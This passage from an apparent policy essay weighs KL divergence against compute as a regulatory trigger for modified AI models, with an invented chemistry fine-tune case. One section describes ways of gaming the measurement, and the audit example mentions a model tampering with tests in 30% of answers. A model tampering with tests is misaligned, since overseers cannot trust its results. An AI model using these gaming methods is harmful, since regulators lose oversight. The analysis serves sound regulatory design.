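Other people can repeat the measurement only if the rule fixes the prompts, temperature, answer length and other settings that can distort an audit. The rule also has to specify what happens if the threshold falls inside the estimate's confidence interval. Compute is much simpler, and the Commission describes it as reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate. They can also estimate it in advance, and a provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model *will* cross 10²⁵ FLOP. Nobody can measure a model's divergence before the model exists, so a divergence rule could delay a release but could not give regulators advance notice of a training run.

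The biggest gap is the weak link between divergence and harm. As the section on guarantees showed, a model can become a million times more likely to write a weapon recipe with a divergence of 0.018 bits, while a new greeting can produce a divergence of 10 bits. Divergence also counts improvements in safety. Suppose a model complies with a type of dangerous request 90% of the time, and its developer trains it to refuse 99.9% of the time. That change requires a divergence of at least 3.3 bits on those requests, so a strict enough limit would forbid it.

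Compute is also a loose guide to harm, but it tends to rise with capability across many models. Nobody has shown a similar relationship for divergence. The best evidence so far links divergence to forgetting, but that link doesn't generalize well across tasks or model sizes.

A regulator could look for such a link with a procedure that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose for cheaper indicators, such as compute, cost and the amount of data:

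1. Pick a common way of modifying models.
2. Apply it to several models in systematically varied amounts.
3. Measure how much each model's capabilities change.
4. Set a threshold on the indicator only if it predicts that change well.

To test KL divergence this way, the regulator would add it to the list of indicators and measure changes in dangerous behavior as well as capabilities. The results may differ by type of modification. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one, and a divergence figure doesn't show which happened.

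### Lowering the figure without lowering the risk

Once a number has legal consequences, developers have a reason to target it, and Goodhart's law applies to the regulator's measure as much as to a reward model. All figures below are illustrative.

A developer can get a large change past a limit by measuring each release from the one before it. Suppose the limit is 5 bits and the whole change measures 40. The developer splits the change into four equal releases. Divergence can grow with the square of the shift, in which case each release measures 40/16, or 2.5 bits, and all four pass.

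The measurement depends on which prompts are chosen. The release in the specimen audit measured 21.7 bits, and nearly half of that came from the 10% of prompts that involved coding. Leaving out those prompts and reweighting the rest lowers the figure to 13.5 bits, but it also excludes the tasks where the model tampers with tests.

A developer can get under a limit on total bits by shortening the test answers. If a model departs from its reference by 0.07 bits per token, a 500-token answer measures 35 bits. Stopping every test answer at 250 tokens halves the figure, even though users still get the full answers. A developer can get under a per-token limit by lengthening the answers instead, since adding long passages that the reference would have written in almost the same way lowers the average.

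On coding tasks, the release in the specimen audit measured 95 bits, and the rise in test tampering accounted for only 0.83 of them. The developer could train the model to return to the wording and style of its reference model without reducing the tampering. The measurement might then fall to about one bit, and the model would still tamper with the tests in 30% of its answers.

A regulator can prevent the first three by keeping its own copy of the reference, writing secret prompts and setting the answer length itself. These precautions don't prevent the last one, because it really does lower the divergence. The last one is also the easiest to do by accident, because a KL penalty during training tends to remove the changes that add the least reward per bit, and harmless changes of style are often removed first.

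### One fine-tune, two verdicts

In this invented case, a company downloads an open model with 200 billion parameters that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It fine-tunes the model on 20 million tokens of chemistry questions and answers. The fine-tuning takes 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, by the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token. To become a provider under the one-third test, the company would have to use 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 280,000 times as much.

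The original model answered 1% of dangerous chemistry requests and refused the rest, while the fine-tuned model answers 95%. Suppose a divergence rule requires a new evaluation whenever a model moves more than 20 bits per answer from the original on any group of the regulator's prompts.

| | Result | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used in the modification | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No new duties |
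| KL on ordinary prompts | 4 bits | 20 bits | No new evaluation |
| KL on dangerous requests | 30 bits | 20 bits | New evaluation |

The divergence test gives the better result, but only because the rule applies it to each group of prompts separately. If dangerous requests make up 5% of the total, the overall average is 5.3 bits and the fine-tune passes. It could also pass with the groups kept separate, because going from 1% to 95% compliance requires only 6 bits. The other 24 come from changes in how the answers read, which the company could undo.

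The rule would also raise false alarms. If the company had used the same compute to make the model answer in the format of a laboratory report, the divergence could easily exceed 20 bits without making the model more dangerous.

The case also suggests that divergence is most useful on prompts for which nobody has written a test. A high figure there is a reason for the regulator to read the answers and find out what changed. A regulator that already has a set of dangerous requests can count how many the new model answers, and the jump from 1% to 95% is far more informative than a divergence of 30 bits.

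### A limit, a trigger or a reported figure

A regulator could use the same measurement in three ways.

| Use | What happens above the line | If the figure is misleadingly high | If it is misleadingly low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | The developer may not release the model | Users lose a harmless or safer model | A dangerous model gets legal approval |
| Trigger | The developer has to evaluate the model again | The developer pays for an unnecessary evaluation | The model misses one evaluation |
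| Reported figure | There is no line | Readers worry needlessly | Readers may be falsely reassured |

A hard limit is the worst of the three for general-purpose models. It relies most heavily on a number whose connection with harm is unknown, it can block safety repairs, and it gives developers the strongest reason to game the measurement.

Errors do less harm in a trigger, because most of them lead only to an unnecessary evaluation. The 10²⁵ FLOP line already works somewhat like a trigger, since crossing it leads to closer scrutiny and the provider can contest the result. A divergence trigger would fit most naturally in the Commission's test for modified models. The test is in the Commission's own guidelines, and the Commission has said that its approach may change as technology evolves, so it could probably add a second indicator without new legislation. Either indicator should then be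 enough to require an evaluation. A low divergence should never excuse a developer from an evaluation it would otherwise have to do, because the trigger would then become a way of getting approval.

Nobody yet knows where to set the threshold, which is the best argument for having developers report figures first. They would publish the divergence for each group of prompts, with the reference and settings, alongside the results of behavioral tests. They would have less reason to game the number if it carried no direct penalty. After a year or two, a regulator could check whether the models with high figures were the ones that developed new problems. If they were, it could use the data to set a threshold. If not, it would have avoided writing a useless one into law.

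A hard limit might still suit a narrower product. If a hospital has approved a model for one task, such as summarizing patients' records, it wants the model to keep behaving as it did during the approval tests. Any large change is then reason enough to stop using the model until someone has checked it, even if the change is an improvement.
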